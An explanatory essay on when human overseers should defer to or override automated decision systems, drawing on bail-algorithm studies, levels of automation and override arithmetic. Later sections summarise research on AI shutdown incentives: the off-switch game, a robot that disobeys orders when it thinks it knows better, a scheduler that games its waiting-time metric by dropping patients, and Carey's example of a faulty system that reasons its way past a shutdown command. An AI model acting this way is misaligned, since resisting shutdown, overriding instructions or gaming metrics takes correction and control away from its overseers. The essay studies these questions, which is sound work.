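# Deference or intervention: when people overseeing AI decision systems should override them

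## What it means to defer or to intervene by default

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies, airlines and firms use software to recommend or make decisions, and they usually keep a person in place who can reject its output. This arrangement is commonly called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as monitoring how a system runs and what it puts out, and intervening when a risk calls for action. People disagree about how readily the person should intervene. Some think the system's decision should stand unless there is some special reason to reject it, while others think the person should examine each case and act on their own judgement.

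In a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, judges decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court, and again on the risk of a new arrest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces the report on one defendant, who scored 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. A pretrial services officer recommended detention instead, noting that the defendant posed a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, showed signs of mental illness that might lead to harm, and was already out on pretrial release for similar charges. A judge who reads all this might want to detain the defendant.

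The algorithm here is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions or recommends them to someone. This broad definition is common. The US Congress's Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Albright (2025) quotes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes systems that run on fixed rules without AI. If a system only makes recommendations, they count here as its decisions.

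The judge is the overseer, the person with authority to accept, change or stop the system's decision. An overseer overrides the system whenever they reject its decision, so a judge who detains this defendant overrides the algorithm. Under a deference default, the system's decision stands unless the overseer has a specified kind of reason to reject it. Under an intervention default, no decision takes effect until the overseer has judged the case and agreed.

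### What a default settles

A default determines what happens if the overseer does nothing. Suppose an AI system recommends releasing a defendant and the judge never opens the file. The defendant is released under a deference default but stays in jail under an intervention default.

The default also determines what a judge has to justify. Under a default of deference, a judge who detains a defendant the system recommended releasing must have a reason, and a bad feeling about the defendant is not enough. If the default is to intervene, the recommendation counts only as far as it persuades the judge, who needs a reason to accept it as much as to reject it.

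Real institutions mix the two defaults. In American bail courts, a recommendation usually has no effect until a judge acts on it, which looks like an intervention default, but courts differ in what they require of a judge who disagrees. Judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied may override for any reason. In Kentucky, Albright reports, a judge had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to an officer over the phone was enough. The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) require a court that departs from the recommendation to explain why in the release document. New Jersey therefore combines an intervention default, since a judge has to approve every release, with part of a deference default, since the judge has to explain every disagreement.

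Overseers can feel pressure to justify departing from a recommendation even when their formal duty to do so is slight. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it, but take the blame alone if they depart from it. This would explain why Kentucky judges became more lenient once the state attached recommendations to risk levels that most of them had already been using. An official who calls a recommendation "only advice" may therefore be setting a stronger default than the phrase suggests.

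### The four outcomes of oversight

The system's decision can be right or wrong, and the overseer can accept it or override it. For a recommendation to release, the combinations look like this.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System is right | Right accepted: the defendant goes home and comes to court | Right overridden: the judge jails someone who would have come to court |
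| System is wrong | Wrong accepted: the defendant goes home and commits a new offence | Wrong overridden: the judge jails someone who would have committed a new offence |

Overseers who defer by default risk accepting wrong decisions, because they may never look hard enough to find them. Intervening by default creates the risk of overriding correct decisions, since overseers can make mistakes of their own in every case. Stricter rules against one error usually lead to more of the other. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for oversight that keeps both errors low enough for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. They treat this as a more demanding goal than having a person catch errors or take over when the system fails.

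Using the table requires a standard for which decisions are right. Bail has an unusually clear one, since the law in this city lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Still, only many cases together can show whether the judge or the algorithm is choosing badly, because releasing a defendant with a one-in-ten risk may have been sensible even if that defendant reoffends. In sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may have several aims, two people can put the same result in different cells.

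Some of the cells also cannot be observed. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that in bail, lending and similar settings, a mistake comes to light only after a lenient decision. People can see when a released defendant reoffends, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. When the algorithm recommends release, the public therefore sees the judge's mistaken acceptances but never the mistaken overrides. When it recommends detention, only the mistaken overrides are visible. An overseer who learns only from visible mistakes will drift towards jailing defendants, whichever default is in force.

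### Replacing a decision and stopping one

There are two kinds of override, and they require different things of the overseer. A replacement puts the overseer's own decision in place of the system's, while a veto only stops or delays the system's decision. Of the interventions that Gaube and colleagues list, correcting an output is a replacement, halting a process is a veto, and flagging a case or escalating a decision works as a veto if the decision waits for the answer.

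To justify replacing a system's decision, the overseer needs grounds for thinking that their own decision is better. A veto requires only that the system's decision is doubtful and that waiting would do little harm. This difference grows with the number of options. If the only choices are release and detention, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but an overseer who spots a real error in a drug dose or a sales forecast can still substitute a worse figure.

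Whether an overseer can veto a decision without causing harm depends on the setting. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia ran an automated system called Robodebt that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. An official who held back a doubtful notice would have caused the government some delay in collecting money. But a judge who takes another day to decide on bail keeps the defendant in jail for that day.

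### Approval before action, and supervision with a power to interrupt

Designers can build oversight in two main ways. In approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. In supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. The distinction is usually traced to a scale of ten levels of automation by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the scale to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The right-hand column below shows what each level implies for an overseer who stays silent.

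| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer's choice takes effect |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), only on request (8), or only if the computer itself decides to (9) | The computer's choice has already taken effect |
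| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The computer's choice has already taken effect |

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer picks the action and a person can block it. Up to level 5, the computer does not act unless the overseer responds, but from level 6 onward it goes ahead without a response. At level 10, no one oversees the computer.

Approval therefore fits the intervention default and supervision fits the deference default, but people may not act as the system's design intends. A clerk who approves every suggestion without reading it is deferring, even if the software requires approval. The EDPS briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes but that the system's recommendation steers. It advises organisations that rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran by itself.

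*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) identifies supervision's own weak point. At level 6, in the fuller wording the paper uses, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The summary that most people now cite mentions only a restricted time to veto. Either version works only if the person follows what the computer is doing as it happens, and Johnson and colleagues observe that the level's list of functions does not include stopping. A supervisor who stays silent might agree with the computer, or might just as easily have been looking elsewhere.

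The same authors doubt that the levels form an ordered scale at all. A computer at level 3 only narrows the options, but it may influence the result more than its low rank implies if the person has no other way to learn what the options were. They add that the original table described "a single elemental decisive step" and that later researchers stretched it to cover all activity in complex systems where teams of people and machines work together. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control, and proposes measuring the two separately so that a design can aim for a lot of both. These are fair criticisms of the scale as a guide to design, but they don't affect the difference between levels 5 and 6.

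### Information, bias and confidence

Private information means facts about the case that the overseer has and the system lacks. Angelova and colleagues use X for the characteristics available to both the algorithm and the judge, and V for those available only to the judge. The algorithm's score, a(X), can depend only on X. The judge can estimate the same risk from X, V and the score.

People who have private information don't always use it well. Some of it, such as a defendant's looks, predicts nothing, and some is less private than it seems. One of the officer's three reasons for detention was that the defendant was already on pretrial release for a similar charge. The agency already uses pretrial release status to calculate its risk scores, so only the similarity of the charges was new. A judge who treats the whole reason as new information counts the release status twice.

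Overseers can defer to a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

Overseers must decide when to trust their own judgement, so their calibration also matters. Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a judge is well calibrated, about 30% of the defendants given a 30% chance of missing court will miss it. The Brier score is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A judge who gives a defendant an 80% chance of missing court scores 0.04 if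 the defendant misses it and 0.64 if the defendant turns up, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Both measures need numerical probabilities, so neither can be applied to labels alone, such as the "low", "moderate" or "high" risk ratings that Kentucky's officers gave judges.

### Being right and being in charge

People arguing about oversight often confuse who is more often right with who should hold authority. Someone can believe that the algorithm predicts better than any judge and still want the judge to decide, because voters can remove a judge. Someone who thinks the judge predicts better may still want the algorithm's recommendation to be binding, so that defendants with the same record get the same treatment in every courtroom.

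In the model that Angelova and colleagues use, the algorithm recommends release when its risk score is at or below a cut-off, and the judge releases when the judge's own estimate of the risk is at or below a personal cut-off. The judge could want to detain someone the algorithm recommends releasing because the judge's estimate is higher, or because the judge tolerates less risk than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off. Data on who predicts better can settle a disagreement over the estimate, but not one over how much risk to tolerate, which is about how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed hearing or one new crime.

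Kentucky's rules set up a dispute of the second kind. Its algorithm gave defendants up to 24 points, and from June 2011 the state recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32% of cases, and Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched their practice. Because changing the cut-off would not have changed anyone's points, a judge who overrode the recommendation might have accepted the algorithm's prediction and disagreed only with the legislature about where to set the cut-off.

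### The case for each default

Suppose a system has a better record than its overseer on cases of a certain type, with two possible decisions in each. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so the system must be right in most of the cases where they disagree. An overseer who overrides the system at every disagreement is exactly as accurate as they would be alone, so the system adds no accuracy. The core of the argument for deference is that disagreement alone is poor evidence that the system is wrong, so the overseer should need a further reason to override it, such as a decisive fact outside the system's data or a sign of malfunction. In a 1983 passage quoted in the EDPS briefing, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted the oddity of installing automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asking the operator to check that it is doing the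 job.

The argument for intervening by default starts from the fact that a system's good record describes past cases, and the current case may be unlike them. A system cannot weigh a fact that nobody gave it, and the EDPS briefing warns that it often cannot detect when a case lies beyond its competence, so someone else has to notice. An overseer who waits for a special reason before examining a case will rarely find one, because details such as the note about mental illness come to light only when somebody reads the file. The defendant also stands to lose a job or a home after a few days in jail, and can reasonably expect that a person considered the matter and can explain the decision.

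A defender of deference can let the judge study every file but allow detention against the recommendation only for approved kinds of reasons. The dispute then narrows to what the judge may do after reading the note, and whether a judge who feels that this defendant is different is usually correct.

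## When an override improves a decision, in theory

Suppose the judge has read the file and thinks the algorithm is wrong about this defendant. Whether an override is more likely to improve the decision or make it worse depends on how often the judge and the algorithm are each right about similar cases. Whether it is worth making also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Simple arithmetic shows when to override, and the answer differs depending on whether the override replaces the decision or stops it.

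### Replacing a yes-or-no decision

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its overseer is right 80% of the time. Every decision has two options, one of which is right, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Assume for now that the system's errors and the overseer's are independent, so the overseer is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

In 100 cases, the system and the overseer will both be right in about 72 and both wrong in 2. The system alone will be right in 18 and the overseer alone in 8. They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69%. An overseer who knows only that the two disagree should let the system's decision stand.

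Overseers usually know more than this, because they find some cases easier than others. Call the overseer's chance of being right about a certain kind of case c, and the system's chance a. The overseer is right and the system wrong with probability c(1 − a), and the reverse happens with probability a(1 − c). Replacing the system's decision helps if the first probability is larger than the second, which simplifies to c > a. In this example a is 90%, so the overseer should replace the decision only where their own chance of being right is above 90%.

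That figure is the overseer's chance of being right before they learn what the system decided. An overseer who is 95% likely to be right about a case has only a 68% chance once the system turns out to disagree, because the disagreement is evidence that the overseer is wrong. Replacing the system's decision is still more likely to help than harm, but about a third of those replacements will make the decision worse. An overseer who has already lowered their confidence because of the disagreement should compare it with 50% instead of 90%, to avoid counting the system's decision twice.

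### Telling clear cases from unclear ones

Suppose half of the overseer's cases are clear and half are unclear. The overseer gets 95% of the clear cases right and 65% of the unclear ones, which still averages 80%. The system is right 90% of the time in both halves.

| What the overseer does | Decisions that are right |
| --- | --- |
| Replaces the system's decision at every disagreement | 80% |
| Always defers | 90% |
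| Replaces it only in clear cases | 92.5% |
| Does the same, but takes 20% of the unclear cases for clear ones | 90% |

An overseer who replaces the system's judgement only in clear cases gains little, and can easily lose that gain by misjudging which cases are clear. In 1,000 cases, an overseer who sorts them perfectly gets 475 of the 500 clear ones right, compared with 450 for the system. An overseer who mistakes a fifth of the unclear cases for clear ones also replaces the system's judgement in another 100. They get 65 of those right where the system would have got 90, which cancels the gain of 25. This overseer is right in 540 of the 600 cases that seem clear to them, or 90%, the same rate as the system.

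An overseer who misses a clear case loses an advantage of 5 percentage points, while one who mistakes an unclear case for a clear one loses 25. Overseers should therefore override only if they are at least 83% sure that the case is clear. Whether this rule helps depends on how well people know when they are right, which researchers have measured directly.

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 98% of decisions right, since both are wrong in only 2%. Real attempts fall far short of that. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people's majority answers with those of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions that included fact-checking and spotting deception. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, but choosing between them by confidence raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to only 69.3%.

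### When both make the same mistakes

People and systems often go wrong on the same cases, perhaps because both rely on the same false entry in a police record. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI models judging the same claims, and it holds for any two judges. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

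p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the system errs 10% of the time and the overseer 20%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation cannot exceed 0.67, because at that value the overseer is wrong every time the system is.

| Correlation | They disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree | System's errors that the overseer gets right |
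| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 69% | 97% | 8 in 10 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 75% | 94% | 5 in 10 |
| 0.41 | 16% | 81% | 92% | 3 in 10 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% | 89% | None |

The third row uses a correlation between people and AI models that Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. On 12.7% of items, that answer was right and the answer from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was wrong. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 22%.

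Showing people the system's answers seems to make the overlap worse. On the items Sonnet had got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet and 36.7% when they had no help. Shi and colleagues did not design this comparison to isolate cause and effect, but it suggests that an overseer should form an opinion before looking at the recommendation.

The rule c > a still holds when errors are correlated, as long as both figures describe the same kind of case. But the system's overall 90% may be the wrong figure to use, because the cases that are clear to the overseer are often also easy for the system. If the system is right in 95% of the clear cases and 85% of the unclear ones, it still averages 90%, but the overseer no longer has any advantage in the clear cases. The correlation between their errors is then only about 0.06, so a weak tendency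 to find the same cases easy is enough to remove the reason for replacing the system's decisions.

A well-calibrated overseer can still be wrong every time they override the system. Suppose an overseer is 95% sure of their answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. If the system disagrees only in the five cases where the overseer is wrong, every override is an error. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a more general result for yes-or-no decisions. Any fixed rule that combines the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a decision will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate judge, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge.

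The theorem shows that confidence alone cannot guarantee that selective overriding works. Because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that selective overriding usually fails. Peng and colleagues see two ways to do better. The judges' errors can be independent, which nobody can count on with a person and an algorithm, or someone can learn from records of both judges' predictions and the outcomes. Without such records, the only safe arrangement is for one party to decide and the other to override only when certain. This closely resembles deferring to the algorithm by default, but the theorem applies equally when the person decides and the algorithm catches obvious errors.

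If an overseer in doubt consults a second AI model, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models' errors may be correlated. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of the two models they tested, higher than between either model and people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve. Choosing a model from a different developer's family may not help much. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but two models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for models from the same family.

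### Unfamiliar cases

The system's 90% accuracy is an average over past cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that comparisons of accuracy require known outcomes, so a decision-maker cannot learn from them whom to rely on in the current case. Such comparisons also don't show whether an advantage will last when the cases change.

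Suppose a tenth of the cases are of a kind that was rare in the system's training data. The system gets 60% of these right and 93.3% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. An overseer who is right 80% of the time on both kinds should replace the system's decision whenever they disagree on an unfamiliar case, which would raise overall accuracy to 92%. The accuracy an overseer must exceed to justify replacement is now 60% on these cases, down from 90%. An override can therefore improve the decision even when the overseer is quite unsure of the answer, provided they recognise that the case is unlike those the system handles well. Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which one rare fact outside the data makes the usual prediction wrong, is an extreme example.

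If unfamiliar cases grow from a tenth of the total to half, the system's accuracy falls to 76.7%. The system is then less accurate than the overseer, though its published accuracy is still 90%. But the overseer may also find these cases unfamiliar, and an overseer who gets only 55% of them right should keep deferring.

### The veto rule

An overseer with a veto only has to stop enough bad decisions to make up for the good ones they stop by mistake. A veto therefore pays if

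chance of a bad decision × loss × share of bad ones caught

is greater than

chance of a good decision × gain × share of good ones wrongly stopped.

The first product is the harm the overseer prevents, and the second is the benefit the overseer forgoes. The rule follows from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which calculates the value of letting a fallible person block a robot's action. In that calculation, the person's error rate can differ between good and bad actions.

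Suppose 90% of the system's actions are good, with a gain of 1, and 10% are bad, with a loss of 5. Stopping an action yields 0. Under the rule, oversight helps only if 0.5 times the catch rate exceeds 0.9 times the false-stop rate, so the catch rate must be more than 1.8 times the false-stop rate. Without oversight, the average action is worth 0.4. An overseer who catches 60% of bad actions and wrongly stops 20% of good ones raises this to 0.52. If the overseer wrongly stops 40% of good actions instead, the average falls to 0.34, which is worse than having no oversight.

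The overseer who is right 80% of the time on good and bad actions alike has a catch rate four times their false-stop rate, so their veto raises the average to 0.62. The same person should still not replace the 90% system's decisions at every disagreement. The difference comes from the stakes. If the loss were 1 instead of 5, the catch rate would have to be nine times the false-stop rate, and the overseer would fall well short. Nine to one is also the odds that a 90% system is right, so with equal stakes the veto rule and the replacement rule set the same threshold.

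For a single action with these stakes, a veto is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes one in six. The general rate of harm is one in ten, so a modest warning sign is enough to justify a veto. But reviews take time, and if the time each one takes is worth more than 0.22, the overseer with 80% accuracy no longer adds value by reviewing every action.

### Irreversible harm and dangerous stops

So far, stopping a good action has meant losing it for ever, but often the action is only delayed. Suppose a second review correctly decides which stopped actions to release, so the loss from stopping a good one falls from 1 to 0.1. The catch rate then needs to be only 0.18 times the false-stop rate, which even someone stopping actions at random would achieve. Allowing an irreversible action leaves no such second chance. If a system deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, learning the next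 day that this was a mistake does not bring them back. Stopping an action keeps both choices open, which has additional value when more information is on the way.

Deference is also favoured when actions are easy to reverse, for the same reason. If staff can notice a bad action and undo it so that the loss is 0.5 instead of 5, the catch rate must be 18 times the false-stop rate for overriding to help. Few overseers could manage that, so most would do better to let the system act and correct its mistakes afterwards.

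Stopping can also do harm. A self-driving car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway puts its passengers in danger. Suppose every stop does 2 units of harm. Catching a bad action now prevents a net 3 units of harm instead of 5, and stopping a good one does 3 units instead of 1, so the catch rate must be more than nine times the false-stop rate for the veto to help. Once a stop does as much harm as the bad action, no veto can improve the outcome. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accordingly treats the right shutdown behaviour as dependent on the circumstances. Designers can change those circumstances, for example by having the car pull over before it stops.

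### The off-switch game

A human's veto is useful only if the system leaves it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to leave it working. In the game, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action to a human and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action is good. The human knows whether it is good, but cannot write down all their preferences in advance.

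If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good for the robot as any other choice, because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. With the payoffs used above, acting at once is worth 0.4 on average and waiting is worth 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since a free and accurate answer can't leave a decision-maker worse off. The robot gains from waiting whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, and gains nothing if it is already certain.

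Real people make mistakes, so the researchers also considered a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is zero, the person is always right, and as β rises, their choices approach a coin toss. Mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. The formula gives these results for the same payoffs.

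| β | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Average payoff from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 73% | 1% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 58% | 16% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 55% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

Acting without asking is worth 0.40, so the person's off switch stops being useful when β is just below 4. At that point the person still blocks most of the bad actions, but also over 40% of the good ones.

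Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if its switch went off at random. The paper's example of a case where an off switch does more harm than good is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and whether the toddler pressed the button would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

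A machine does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Designers could strengthen its incentive to wait by making it very unsure of itself, but this would also make it less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the off-switch game knows everything that matters about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player has some private information. In one example, a program has code for deleting a user's files. The program can detect whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. Code for the new version crashes a computer running the old one, while code for the old version merely fails on a computer running the new one.

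If the program always asks first, the average payoff is 1. A user with the old version can't tell which code the program wants to run and refuses every time, even when the code would have worked. If the program runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Requiring approval for every action is therefore not always best, even when the overseer reasons perfectly and shares the system's goals. Garber and colleagues also prove that when one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss.

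*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated choices between acting and asking, and adds a penalty for interaction. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps that penalty and adds private information on both sides. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has partly collapsed. The robot's sensors have detected a damaged bracket, but the operator thinks there is only a 30% chance of one. By the operator's estimate, the expected payoff is 49, so letting the robot proceed looks sensible.

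An operator who relies on the general odds would approve the action even if the robot asked, so the robot sees no point in asking and goes ahead. If both sides treat a request as a sign of danger, the operator stops the action and the shelf stays up. Tong calculates that this shared understanding produces an average gain of 96, after subtracting 100 for each request. This is a reason for real overseers to separate routine requests from warnings, because people who receive both in the same form are likely to judge a warning by the system's good average performance.

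### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the same relationship from the robot's side. A person gives a robot orders, and the robot can follow them or act on its own estimate of what the person wants, which it learns from the orders. The paper proves that blind obedience is best only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger the eventual gain from disobeying, though the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are a poorer guide to what the person wants.

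This result counts against overseers who insist on having their way, but it depends on the robot's model including everything people care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the relevant features in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. Missing features make the robot wrong and also make it more likely to reject correction. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage, because the robot became more obedient and still outperformed one that followed every order.

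The paper tests a partial remedy in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can account for them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. The paper concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

### A good record and a system with different aims

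A record of 1,000 decisions is good evidence of how often a system will be right about similar cases. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The record is much weaker evidence of the system's aims, because systems with different aims can make the same decisions for a long time.

Suppose a hospital wants patients treated sooner and uses a scheduling system that minimises recorded waiting times. The system does what the hospital wants as long as treating patients is the only way to shorten those times. Then an update lets it shorten them by removing patients from the list without treating them. Its earlier record would not have revealed the mismatch between its objective and the hospital's. If the hospital initially put the chance of such a mismatch at 1%, and a mismatched system would have made the same decisions before the update as a well-matched one, the estimate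 should still be 1% after a million good decisions.

The off-switch result doesn't remove this worry, since it assumes that the robot shares the human's goals and correctly represents its own uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. In one example, there is a 10% chance that programmers have made a sign error in the system's goals, and in half of those cases the faulty system causes a loss of 50. This 5% risk gives an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the system's maximum gain of 2. Telling the system to shut down doesn't help if it can decide whether to comply, because the faulty system calculates that continuing is better.

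If the designers instead build in a shutdown that takes effect whatever the system calculates, the person can get 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the system can find a way around the point where the shutdown applies. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists in case all other assurances fail, so it shouldn't depend on the system's goals being right. An institution could reasonably defer to a system's decisions for years and still keep a way to cut off the system's access to accounts or machinery without its cooperation.

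## Arguments from authority, accountability and rights

When a judge uses a bail algorithm, the law still puts the judge in charge of the decision, and the defendant can ask the judge to explain it. Some arguments about overrides therefore concern what it means to accept an authority, or what officials owe the people they decide about, as well as whether the person or the system is right more often.

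### Why an authority replaces one's own reasoning

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, made the best-known philosophical case for deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his normal justification thesis, an authority such as a government has a legitimate claim to people's obedience if they will probably act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. For example, a patient who wants to get well already has reasons to take the right drug. A doctor meets Raz's condition if following the doctor's advice serves those reasons better than studying pharmacology would.

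Raz also thought that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons instead of becoming one more thing to weigh. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, recounts Raz's example of a soldier who receives an order that seems unjustified. The soldier may still believe the order is wrong, but takes it as a reason not to act on their own view, which Raz calls an exclusionary reason. Similarly, an overseer under a deference default may disagree with the system but may not override it for that reason alone.

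Raz argues that someone who knows an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do would do better to defer to it every time than to give its view extra weight. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the argument in full. It supposes that the person makes up their own mind first, then adds some weight to the authority's answer wherever the two differ. Their error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changes their decision, but stays higher in the cases where they keep their own answer.

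In the earlier example, the system is right 90% of the time and the overseer 80%. If the extra weight makes the overseer switch in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the overseer gets about 85 cases in 100 right, compared with 90 by always deferring.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski supports the same conclusion with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, while rats always choose green. The rats are right 75% of the time, and the people only 62.5%. An overseer who knows that a system gets a quarter of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, but not which ones, and reverses a quarter of them at random would also be right only 62.5% of the time.

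Both arguments assume that the overseer cannot tell which cases the authority gets wrong. Raz says so explicitly, specifying that there is "no other relevant information available". But the overseer who could pick out the clear cases raised accuracy to 92.5% by overriding only in those, which is better than always deferring. Raz's argument therefore counts against overriding a system merely because the overseer disagrees with it, but it doesn't show that overseers should ignore how sure they are if being sure is a good sign of being right.

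In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè classes Raz's view as an indirect theory, one that recommends an imperfect procedure because that procedure does best in the long run. An overseer who accepts this view has to let some wrong decisions stand.

### What an authority can and cannot replace

Raz accepts that an authority may cover only certain kinds of cases, and that its directives may replace only certain kinds of reasons. The second limit, which Raz calls scope, helps to distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A judge who finds a defendant's pretrial release status more alarming than the algorithm's score suggests is reweighing a factor already included in the score. But if an officer's note about a threat to a witness was not an input to the algorithm, the score can't replace the judge's reasoning about it. Raz's view gives the judge no reason to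 ignore the note, though the judge may still misinterpret it.

The score also can't determine the cut-off, because predicting missed hearings well gives nobody a right to decide how much risk a city should accept. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, makes the general form of this objection to Raz's theory, arguing that better judgement doesn't confer a right to tell others what to do. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In a later article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create the missing bond between rulers and the people they rule.

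The objection matters for oversight because the algorithm is meant to serve the judge's aims, not the defendant's. The judge wants to release people who will come to court, and may do this better by following the score, while the defendant wants to go home and keep a job. Raz's test can justify the judge's deference to the algorithm, but the court's power over the defendant has to rest on something else, such as laws that voters can change.

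### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

If people could ignore an authority whenever it was wrong, they would have to work out the right answer every time, and the authority would save them no work. Raz concludes that directives must sometimes bind even when mistaken. He leaves open a possible exception for clear mistakes, which he distinguishes from great ones. In his example of a long sum, a whole-number total is clearly wrong if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction, though the error may be less than one. Another total could be wrong by thousands but look ordinary until someone adds the numbers again.

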